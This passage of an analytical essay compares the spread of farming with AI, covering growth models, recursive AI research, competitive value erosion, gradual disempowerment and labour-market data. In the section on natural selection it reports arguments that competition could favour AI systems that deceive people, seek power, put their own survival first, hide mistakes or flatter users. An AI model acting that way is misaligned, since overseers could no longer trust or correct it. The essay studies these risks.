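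Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2020 that the figures from before modern times are too unreliable to establish whether growth gradually sped up, and that the Industrial Revolution could have been a single jump with its own causes. If so, fitting one smooth curve to all of history would make a recent change look like a very old trend.

Kremer also had evidence that does not depend on world totals. When the ice age ended, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and some smaller islands. By about 1500, the larger areas had denser populations and more advanced technology, as the theory predicts. However, there are only a handful of these regions, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

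In the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) replies that the case for explosive growth does not need steady acceleration. Growth was clearly far faster after the Industrial Revolution than before, whether the change came from a smooth process or a new mode of growth. Economists can also model what AI would do to research and production without ancient figures. This reply is sound, but it makes the farming revolution much less important to the forecast, which then depends on how AI research works today.

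### Whether AI research can speed itself up

The newest models apply the population-and-ideas loop to AI companies to examine whether better AI can accelerate AI research even if the number of computers and human researchers stays fixed. These models use measurements from the last few years, whereas Roodman was still estimating the loop from thousands of years of output in May 2026.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how strong the loop would have to be. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and made the calculation in three steps:

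- Better algorithms let a company reach the same ability with less computing. An improvement of 2.7 times raises the index by about 6.5 points.
- Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so multiplying research effort by 2.7 should produce another improvement of 2.7 times.
- The loop therefore sustains itself if a gain of 6.5 points multiplies research effort by at least 2.7. This requires about 15% more research effort for each point.

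Anthropic's engineers estimated that its AI, Claude, made them four times as productive after the index had risen by 16 points. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is too high, so the true gain per point is probably lower. On these numbers the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but the gain per point seems to be increasing.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that the loop needs two kinds of progress. AI must become able to do a larger share of research tasks, because the tasks left to people would otherwise slow the whole loop. It must also do more work per computer, because a fixed number of computers would otherwise be spread over more and more tasks. Tadepalli compares this second kind of progress to population growth among automated researchers, so it has the same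 role as births in Kremer's theory.

For each kind of progress, Tadepalli estimated how many times it doubles when total research effort doubles. The loop can sustain itself only if both figures are above 1. The estimates were 3.45 for the share of tasks (plausible range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for work per computer (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that drew values from such ranges, the loop sustained itself 49% of the time. The result depended most on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that differ tenfold.

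In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in December that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in AI ability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated. This makes a software loop more plausible, because AI systems can improve algorithms much faster than anyone can build chip factories. But algorithms can improve quickly without that progress feeding on itself, and researchers need many computers to test their ideas. Kaplan still describes computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

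There is also direct evidence of faster AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative.

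METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would have bought more computing power to test the extra ideas. In one model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If AI doubles research labour and computing power stays the same, progress is 46% faster. It becomes twice as fast only if computing power doubles too. The feedback loop therefore exists, but because Anthropic also added computers that year, the year's results are not evidence that progress would keep accelerating without them.

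Another difficulty is that some algorithms help only when companies train very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which a model's ability equals its training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or compute, whichever is smaller. If compute stays at 10, raising algorithm quality from 2 to 10 raises ability from 20 to 100, but further improvements add nothing until compute also increases.

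Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this weakens the loop but thinks the effect is small. It would be large if companies measured progress by comparing today's algorithms with very old ones on today's huge models, because some of the gains attributed to algorithms would have depended on added computing power. Davidson guesses that companies instead compare algorithms every few months, when computing power has changed little, but only the companies have the data to settle this.

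Even a self-sustaining loop in AI research might not become a new growth mode for the world economy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become extremely good at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as writing faster code, without improving as much at other work. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Farming also took thousands of years to dominate world output, though AI would take far less time if it doubled the economy every few weeks.

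### Faster growth without better lives

Hanson's figures imply that farming raised world output to about 190 times (7.6 doublings) what foraging alone would have produced. Incomes stayed near subsistence, so nearly all of the extra output fed additional people. The growth curve would look the same whether those people were healthier or sicker than foragers, free or enslaved.

AI could separate output from welfare in a different way from farming, because the extra output could go into more machines instead of more people. Suppose 100 people produce 100 units a year. They share 60 equally as wages, and the other 40 go to the ten of them who own the machines. If AI raises output to 1,000 while total wages stay at 60, average income rises tenfold, but 90 of the 100 people gain nothing. Higher wages or taxes on the owners could spread the benefit, but total output would be the same either way.

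Owners can also make the economy grow faster by reinvesting more of its output, which leaves less for people to consume. Suppose machines do all the work, and each year a unit of machinery produces half a unit of output and a tenth of the machinery wears out. If the owners reinvest 40% of output, the economy grows by 10% a year. If they reinvest 80%, it grows by 30%, which is Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. At first, people consume only a third as much as they would with the lower rate of reinvestment. After about seven years, total consumption would be higher in the faster-growing economy, though all of it could still go to the owners.

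## Competition instead of choice, in farming and in AI

Some writers think competition could leave most people worse off in an economy full of AI, even if almost nobody wants that. They cite the spread of farming as a precedent.

### Assadi's evolutionary future

Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The term is neutral, since such a future could turn out well. It excludes competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections, and compromises that leave every side partly dissatisfied.

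Assadi's main historical example is farming, which spread because farmers came to outnumber foragers and could take their land. No institution could have stopped this, and Assadi thinks most people would have rejected the outcome if given a say. Diamond was wrong to call farming a "mistake", because nobody chose it for humanity.

This account explains how farming spread better than how it began. It also covers only part of the problem, because even if every band on Earth had been able to decide together, they could not have foreseen measles or taxes. Assadi accepts that choosing a future takes knowledge of distant consequences as well as agreement, but sets the question of knowledge aside.

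Assadi names three conditions that could prevent a repeat. The first is a world government, which could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Countries might create one by agreement, or one country might conquer the rest. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. The 95% figure is probably too high, because Britain's output rose about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same rise from 15% would give a share of about 76%, though that might still be enough for conquest.

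Strong coordination between states could have the same effect without a single ruler. Assadi gives a small-scale example from Alanya in Turkey, where the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied the fishing community. In the 1970s the fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers policed the system themselves.

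States find this harder, because a state that gains from a deal can use its new strength to demand more. One remedy is for each side to deposit money that it loses if it breaks the agreement. In the earlier game between two neighbouring groups, each got 10 if both foraged, and a group that farmed alone got 12. A penalty of 3 would cut the 12 to 9, less than the group would get by foraging. But somebody would have to hold the deposits and detect when a group had started farming.

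The third condition is a strong advantage for defence, which would let a group ignore its competitors without losing its land. Foragers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean had this protection as long as farmers lacked ships that could reach them. The Moriori also had it until the invasion of 1835.

### A minimum probability

Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

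Assadi gives no figures, but if the three chances were 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the lower bound would be their product, or about 25%. To bring it below 1%, someone would have to put all three chances at about 0.2, or be almost certain that one of the conditions will be met.

The 25% bound assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are absent. If there is a one-in-three chance that things would turn out roughly as people wanted anyway, the bound falls to about 17%. The bound also assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of AI long enough for competition to shape the future. If there is a 10% chance that it does not, the original 25% falls to about 23%.

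Other considerations raise the estimate. States too hostile to form a world government would probably also struggle to coordinate, so the second probability should be higher than if the two were unrelated. The conditions would also have to last. A world government with a 1% chance of collapsing each century would have only a 37% chance of surviving for 10,000 years.

The bound is most useful as a check on confidence. Anyone who dismisses the danger needs a strong reason to expect at least one of the three conditions. The bound does not show that people should try to bring one about, and Assadi warns that a world government could become a tyranny with no outside rival to expose its failures.

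### Value erosion and the open door

In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe calls the harmful version of this process "value erosion". It can happen whenever rivals in a high-stakes contest can improve their performance by giving up something they value, such as safety, privacy or equality. If they all do so, each has given it up without gaining an advantage.

Dafoe uses an auction to estimate how much risk rivals might accept. Two players bid for a prize and both must pay, much as two states in an arms race both face its risks. In a standard version, each player pays on average a third of what the prize is worth to them. A leader who thought winning an AI race mattered as much as avoiding a nuclear war might therefore accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, including that leaders are rational and understand the contest. Dafoe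 thinks a real race could be worse, partly because each side may believe its own work is safer than its rival's.

Dafoe argues that human life did not obviously improve after the Neolithic transition, in reply to the common objection that competition and new technology have improved it over the long run. The gains since the Industrial Revolution may have depended on employers and governments needing educated workers, which AI could change.

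Dafoe later explained the mechanism in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others must adopt it or risk losing their resources to that group. In response to the old argument that technology merely opens a door and forces nothing on people, he said that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

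Dafoe, who now works on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, was answering social constructivists, scholars who study how particular people shaped particular technologies. They have found many dead ends and rival designs in the early history of inventions such as the bicycle. They object that treating a technology as inevitable excuses the people who are choosing to build it.

Both views can be right because they explain different things. Competition may determine that crops cover nearly all the good land, but still leave people to decide who owns the fields and whether girls eat as well as boys. Those decisions can affect welfare as much as the crops do.

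The constructivists are also right that competition can serve as an excuse. Dafoe cites notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, prepared for testimony to Congress, in which he argued that breaking up the company would strengthen Chinese companies. Such a claim may be true, but it also protects the company that makes it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly, though less visibly, because all three need human work and thought. If AI replaces that work and thought, the second reason disappears.

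Their account begins with the economy. In the United States, about 60% of output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Businesses produce what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI becomes better and cheaper than workers, companies that keep human staff will lose business to those that do not. Wages will then shrink, and businesses will produce less for ordinary people. This could happen faster because fewer people will train for jobs they expect AI to take.

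Culture has also depended on people to pass on every story, custom and belief. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems can now create and spread material themselves. An early example is "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. With a few lines of prompting, people could then get another company's model to behave the same way.

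States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even dictators have to keep some of them willing to cooperate. Governments that live on oil money depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state that taxes AI companies and automates its police and army. In Scott's account, early rulers had to limit their demands because farmers could run away. A ruler who did not need farmers would not have that reason to hold back.

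Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. Companies can use their profits from replacing workers to lobby for weaker rules and influence public opinion. A government could tax those profits and pay everyone an income to make up for lost wages. But this could weaken citizens' political power, because they would depend on the state for money and the state would no longer depend on them for taxes.

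People might live comfortably but have little influence over what happens. In a more severe outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until many couldn't afford basic necessities.

The argument probably overstates how much good treatment depends on being useful. Rich countries support many people too old or ill to work, although those people can vote and have working relatives. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests oil money is more dangerous where institutions are already weak.

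Another objection is that people would notice and resist, perhaps with help from AI advisers that served them faithfully. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each step would benefit the company, government or person taking it, and that those who refused would fall behind. This reply applies better to a single company than to a country, which can change the rules for all its companies at once. Disempowerment would therefore require politics to fail as well as markets.

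The paper does not estimate how likely any of this is, but it proposes ways to detect it, such as measuring AI's share of output and of major company decisions. The survey of executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that the economic change has been limited so far.

### What varies, what is copied and what is selected

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied evolutionary theory to AI systems themselves in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires traits that vary, pass from one generation to the next and affect success. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three requirements. He argues that companies and armies will favour systems that can take over human roles, and that competition could also favour systems that deceive people, gain power and put their own survival first.

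The same three requirements provide a test of the comparison with farming:

| | What varies | How it is copied | What makes it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villages | Crops, herds and property rules | Children learn from parents, and neighbours imitate | More surviving children and more land |
| Firms | How much work they give to AI | Managers imitate rivals and hire their staff | Profit and investment |
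| States | Military use of AI, and regulation | Governments imitate allies and rivals | Wealth and security |
| AI systems | Abilities and behaviour | Developers copy files and reuse training data | Test results, price and users' choices |

Selection among villages could work through births and land even if nobody understood it. Firms don't reproduce, so successful practices spread among them mainly when firms grow, fail or imitate each other.

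A practice can spread slowly if it spreads only because firms that use it grow and others fail. If firms that use a practice grow 1% a year faster than the rest, the practice takes about 920 years to go from 1% of the market to 99%. With a 10% advantage, it takes about 96 years. Imitation can be much faster, since many managers can adopt a new tool in the same year. But managers can also copy a practice that doesn't work, or avoid a useful one because the law forbids it.

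Assadi adds that modern technology changes too quickly for selection to finish. In 20 years, a practice with a 10% advantage would grow from 1% of the market to only about 6%, and new technology might have removed the advantage by then. If technological change slowed, selection would have more time to work.

Selection is weaker still among states, because there are only about 200 of them and conquest seldom eliminates one. Leaders build weapons because they fear what might happen to their country, rather than because countries that didn't build them have disappeared. A treaty or better information can change what leaders fear, so this pressure is less like the one that spread farming.

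AI systems best fit the evolutionary pattern in that developers can copy them exactly and in large numbers. If use of one system doubled every month relative to its rivals, its share could go from 1% to 99% in just over a year. Competitors without access to a system's files can still copy some of its abilities by training their own models on its answers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three American rivals had begun sharing information to detect such copying.

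However, developers decide which AI systems to train and release, so the process is closer to breeding than to natural selection. Breeders have made many animals tamer, which counts against Hendrycks's expectation that selection will favour selfishness. But the first farmers unintentionally bred wheat that could not scatter its own seed. Developers could likewise favour a trait by accident if it helped a system pass their tests. The danger is greatest for traits that developers can't see or that customers reward, such as hiding mistakes or telling people what they want to hear.

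### When competitors hold back

Many inefficient practices survive competition. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though it is generally safer and could make their economies more competitive. Religions and constitutions can also last for centuries without being the most efficient arrangements. Assadi argues that modern societies can keep such practices because they are far richer than they need to be to survive. If growth stopped and population caught up again, societies would be less able to keep them.

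States have also restrained some technologies. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which Dafoe attributes partly to a taboo. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and many countries have similar rules on human cloning. These cases show that competition does not always prevent restraint, but they are easier cases than AI. Manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs, and cloning people would give a country little military or economic advantage.

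Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison because they do confer power. But the taboo concerns their use, and states still keep thousands of them. Dafoe also cites several reasons why military AI would be harder to control:

- Dangerous uses are harder to separate from useful ones.
- AI has far more economic value, and more countries and companies can develop it.
- Inspectors can detect a nuclear test more easily than a dangerous cyberweapon.
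- A country gains little from its 300th warhead, but may keep gaining from better AI.

People today can also foresee problems and negotiate, which the first farmers could not do on any large scale. Foresight removes one of the two obstacles that foragers faced, but it helps only if states can trust each other to keep an agreement. AI might make such trust easier by checking compliance, or harder by making deception more effective. Dafoe notes that slow value erosion gives people more time to respond than a sudden disaster would, but may fail to hold their attention.

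### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent case shows what AI companies will and won't hold back. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and said they posed no immediate threat to the public.

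The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. This was more cautious than Anthropic's approach in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a simplified version of a widely used cipher, but neither attack affected systems in use.

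The December statement did not announce a pause in research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work, and that it was unclear whether all of them had done so. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, disputed accounts of such a request.

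The companies defended continued testing by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing discovery (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust codes that have survived attempts to break them, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If adversaries will find a weakness anyway, defenders are better off finding it first. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies also have an interest in continuing their research, but the argument does not depend on their motives.

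Whether continuing the research is safer than pausing it depends on how much the research helps attackers. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 30% chance of finding a weakness alone, and that continued research gives defenders enough warning to replace half of the vulnerable systems in time. If theft of the research raises the rival's chance to 40%, the expected share of systems exposed still falls from 30% to 20%. If theft raises the chance to 70%, the expected share rises to 35%, and a pause would be safer.

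The two companies' separate discoveries support Goldwasser's view that others could find the same weaknesses, though they are weaker evidence about rivals with less advanced models. The case for continuing is also stronger when defenders can act quickly on what researchers find. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to newer encryption without these weaknesses by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that eight technology companies, including these two, had urged other organisations to switch as soon as possible.

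This is real restraint between competitors, but they probably gave up little. Companies earn little by publishing ways to break encryption, and they rely on that encryption themselves. American rivals also share a government that can pressure all of them. According to VandeHei, the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but it has no such power over companies in China. It would be a harder test if rivals in both countries had to give up an ability that customers wanted to buy.

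## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

Writers on AI draw other lessons from the history of farming besides the one about competition. Some cite this history as a reason to expect prosperity, and others as a warning of harm that could last for generations.

### One history, opposite lessons

In *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, David Manheim argues that farming and industry eventually brought great benefits but harmed most of the people they first affected. By his account, the harm lasted about 10,000 years, or 400 generations, for farming and about 100 years for industry. Optimists instead treat farming as an early step towards modern wealth. Manheim quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's general claim that long-term progress has tended to make lives "longer, freer, and more prosperous", and objects that it leaves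 out the people who lived through the change.

The figure for farming is too high for at least some places. In Europe, average height recovered during the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages, and inequality and epidemics worsened at different times from the first fall in height.

Manheim acknowledges reaching the conclusion before looking for more evidence. To extend the argument beyond farming and industry, Manheim asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological changes in history, then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had harmed most people at first. An earlier, more neutral version of the second question had produced a list of benefits. The additional examples (writing, iron, and electricity with computing) are therefore weak support, and the argument depends mainly on farming and industry.

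Tony Lowes, a director of Friends of the Irish Environment, worries more about who receives the gains. In the Irish Examiner's *Could AI be as transformative as the emergence of agriculture?* (2026), he describes a friend in his late 50s who writes code for a small financial firm and may lose his job to AI. Lowes follows Diamond's account of farming and warns that some people will own the "fields" of the AI economy while others find their skills obsolete. This comparison fits later farming better than early farming, because houses in most regions stayed fairly equal for more than a thousand years after farming began. Lowes also argues that Ireland can still decide how to use AI, for example to shorten working hours, but this argument rests on Irish politics rather than the Neolithic comparison.

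Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, claims that if AI eventually replaces human labour in most kinds of work, the closest historical parallels would be the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. The claim is about the size of the change, so optimists and pessimists can both accept it. Garfinkel also compares AI with general purpose technologies such as electricity, which transformed societies slowly and unevenly.

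In *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, Holden Karnofsky finds that life has improved for the average person over about the last 200 years, but he sees no similar trend in the 10,000 years before that. Most of the useful data begin around 1700. A lack of clear improvement is a weaker finding than a decline, and it does not indicate whether AI will help or harm people. It has still influenced the AI debate. Dafoe cites Karnofsky for the claim that the Neolithic did not obviously make life better, so the two writers should not count as independent sources for it.

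Fear of AI did not create the bleak view of farming. Diamond published his essay in 1987, and *Human history in the very long run*, a commentary on Karnofsky's work, was discussing human history when it called farming a breakthrough that "took us backward." Expectations about AI have more influence on the lesson writers draw from farming. Someone who expects AI to remain under human control can point to farming's eventual gains, while someone who expects a dangerous transition can point to the people who died before those gains arrived.

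### Copies in place of children

Population growth is unlikely to absorb the gains from AI the way it absorbed the extra food from farming. Births in rich countries no longer rise much with income, and even a fast-growing population would grow too slowly to keep up. If output grew by 30% a year, it would double in about 2.6 years, while a population growing by 1% a year would increase by less than 3% in that time.

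AI systems can multiply much faster than people, and they could compete with people for work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) draws on an analysis by the researcher Matthew Barnett to describe how wages could fall. More AI workers would make labour plentiful and other things, such as land, scarce. The owners of land and other scarce resources could then take a growing share of output, as landowners did before industrialisation.

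Suppose that the supply of land and energy is fixed and that output is proportional to labour^0.6. If AI copies that do the same work as people increase the labour supply tenfold, output rises about fourfold (10^0.6), and so does the income of the owners of land and energy. But each worker adds less than before, so wages fall to about 40% of their earlier level (10^−0.4). Wages would also fall in a farming valley as it became crowded, but here they fall without any extra births.

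Wages could also fall further than they did under the Malthusian mechanism, in which hunger eventually reduced the number of workers. Companies will keep adding AI copies as long as each earns more than it costs to run. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does an employee's job for $10,000 a year. Competition could push pay for that job towards $10,000 even if a person needed $20,000 to live.

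This result assumes that AI replaces people completely, that companies cannot expand the supply of energy and other inputs, and that production methods stay the same. In the example, methods that made all work 2.5 times as productive would restore the old wage. Drago and Laine mention a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages usually collapse as automation spreads. But if some tasks always need people, wages in the model fall sharply and later recover.

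Another difference from farming favours ordinary people. When a ruler's household eats a sack of grain, nobody else can eat it, but millions of people can use the same software. Dafoe points out that someone on a median wage can use most of the same maps, films and video games as a billionaire, and that free digital services may be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to each smartphone user. AI that gave good medical or legal advice could spread the same way. People could gain a lot even if their incomes did not rise, although cheap advice would not help them pay for land, housing or food.

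### Whether people are needed

Farming made human labour more useful to those in power. A field could employ more people than the same area of wild land, and early rulers went to war to capture workers. AI may do the opposite by reducing the need for human work.

A technology complements workers if it makes their work more valuable, and substitutes for them if it does the work instead. Mechanical calculators did both, since they replaced people who did sums for a living but made other mathematical skills more useful. Dafoe's argument that industry spread freedom because it needed educated workers depends on the idea that industrial machines mostly complemented workers.

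This argument has limits, because early states badly needed workers and some responded by enslaving them. Being needed helped people only when they could also refuse or leave. It is easier to force someone to dig a ditch than to design a good bridge, because an overseer can easily see whether the ditch has been dug. This may be why educated workers gained more freedom than farm labourers. The kind of work people do may matter as much as how much others need it.

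Another job offer gives an employee somewhere else to go, as empty land once did for a farmer. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes an essay in which the economist Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents, makes a similar point. Sperling wants governments to use the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services, instead of relying on cash payments, because "tighter job markets give workers options". A cash payment can replace a lost wage, but it does not enable people to withdraw work that somebody needs.

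### What American job figures show

If AI is already making educated workers less necessary, employers should be hiring fewer of them. Irwin and Brown summarise the main figures from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report on office careers published in November 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute and the nonprofit RAISE US. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than if growth had followed its 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the shortfall came from employers hiring fewer people rather than from workers losing their jobs.

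The size of the gap depends heavily on the trend chosen for comparison. Earlier in 2026, the institute's chief economist, Levanon, estimated a gap twice as large for finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services in *Three Million Missing Jobs*. Raising the expected growth rate since 2019 by about 0.6 percentage points a year would be enough to double a gap of 1.5 million.

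Output in these sectors has kept growing, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *1 big thing* (2026). This fits the idea that companies can produce more with fewer office workers, but AI is only one possible reason. The institute also mentions streamlining and cuts to correct for overhiring during the pandemic, and the November report adds higher interest rates.

Evidence on young workers makes it more plausible that AI has played some role. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed across the wider economy. A US Census Bureau paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.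 Another bureau paper, *You're (not) Hired*, found that hiring of young workers in exposed industries fell soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but one of its tests suggests that some of the trends had begun to change around the start of the pandemic.

Bargaining power could weaken before jobs disappear. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people in different jobs use Anthropic's Claude. In the occupations that used it most, real wage growth was 6.7% lower after 2023, with no detectable loss of jobs. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners had no clear decline. This pattern would fit employers keeping the gains from AI, but low-paid workers' wage growth may also have slowed because the unusually large pay rises that followed the pandemic had ended.

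Layoffs have had a much smaller effect so far. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 job cuts that companies blamed on AI and 319,000 additional construction jobs at data centres. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the cuts go back to May 2023 and that only about 1,200 came in October 2026. Subtracting one total from the other would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, the count leaves out companies that stop hiring, and construction jobs end when the building is finished.

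About a quarter of US businesses use AI, rising to more than 60% in computing and publishing. These figures count a firm that drafts a few emails with AI the same as one that automates a department, so they don't measure how much human work AI has replaced. *Frozen job ladder*, from the bank RBC, argues that it is too early to say AI has permanently changed the job market. If it had, RBC's economists would expect productivity to grow by more than 3% a year, as it did when computers and the internet spread, but the latest figure was 0.8%.

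The figures are also a poor test of Dafoe's larger claim. They cover a few years in one country and measure jobs and pay, not political freedom. A fall in office jobs could reduce people's influence over their employers without affecting their votes, or it could prompt them to demand stronger rights. The figures may miss new occupations as well. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up* warns that standard statistics don't reliably capture jobs created by new technologies. At most, the figures show that demand for some junior office workers has weakened and that AI probably contributed.

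### Years instead of millennia

The change to farming was usually too slow for anyone to compare life before and after it. Many people who started work before ChatGPT will still be working when AI can do most of their current tasks. They can remember what they had before and have monthly job figures. Governments and charities can also respond while the change is happening. ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026) reports the June launch of a bipartisan nonprofit for Americans who lose work to AI.

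Speed makes adjustment harder, however. When change takes centuries, children can grow up learning a way of life different from their parents', but a programmer in his late 50s has to adapt within his own career. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that workers who lose AI-exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find new ones, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most.

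Companies could also lose the skills they would need to use less AI later. Drago and Laine expect automation to begin with a freeze on junior hiring and then move up through each company. Senior employees learned their work in junior jobs, so a company that stops training people may have nobody to replace its senior staff 20 years later. Foragers who relied on crops could lose their knowledge of wild foods in a similar way. Companies would find the loss easier to reverse, because books, recordings and AI systems could preserve much of the knowledge.

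Early results may mislead people even when they are watching closely. Manheim notes that farming first brought more food, and industry first brought jobs and cheap goods, while much of the harm came later. The Malthusian model also has the first farmers doing well and their descendants doing worse. Small effects on employment in 2026 are therefore weak evidence about what more capable AI will do. Lichtenberg reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman Sachs still expects a wave of layoffs, but thinks a job market with little hiring and little firing will last another year.

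Dafoe writes that economists overwhelmingly expect AI to create enough wealth to make everyone better off. Early farmers had no such surplus to share once their population had caught up with the food supply. The main obstacle for AI is more likely to be political. People can see a problem and still disagree about what to do, and those who gain would have to agree, or be forced, to compensate those who lose.

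### Two transitions as a base rate

Manheim starts from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. The cases are past technological revolutions, but Manheim admits that there are very few of them and that it is unclear which ones count as similar.

Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, shows how much this matters. It estimates the chance that the next case will be harmful as (harmful cases + 1) ÷ (all cases + 2). The table applies the rule to different lists of cases, accepting Manheim's judgement of each one. Manheim counts vaccines, sanitation and infection control as changes that helped people from the start.

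| Cases counted | Harmful at first | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Farming and industry | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| Those two, plus writing, iron, and electricity with computing | 5 of 5 | 86% |
| Farming, industry and the three advances in health | 2 of 5 | 43% |
| All eight | 5 of 8 | 60% |

The choice of cases doubles the estimate, from 43% to 86%. Even with only farming and industry, the formula leaves a 5% chance that the true rate is below 37%. It also assumes that the cases are independent examples of the same process, but industry grew out of farming societies. Farming itself began independently in many places, but those cases can only show what tends to happen when people take up farming, not other technologies.

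Manheim argues that the outcomes differ because vaccines help people directly, while technologies that change production or coordination tend to strengthen those who are already powerful. This distinction is more useful than the base rate because we can look for both kinds of effect in AI, which could treat illness and also replace workers. But the division is imperfect. One reader of the essay replied that better sanitation can make a poor country poorer if its population grows faster than its harvests, and the Malthusian model predicts the same when disease declines.

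The record is even weaker evidence about how long the harm might last. Manheim suggests that if farming's bad period lasted 10,000 years and industry's lasted 100, AI's might last about one year. This estimate extrapolates from a single ratio. If farming's bad period lasted 3,000 years, the same method gives about three years for AI.

If highly advanced AI has led to at least a moderately good future by 2040, Manheim gives two-to-one odds that people will widely agree there was a period when AI did more harm than good. A few bad weeks could be enough to make this true, so we can't infer much from the forecast about how much people would suffer.

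### A new tool or a new competitor

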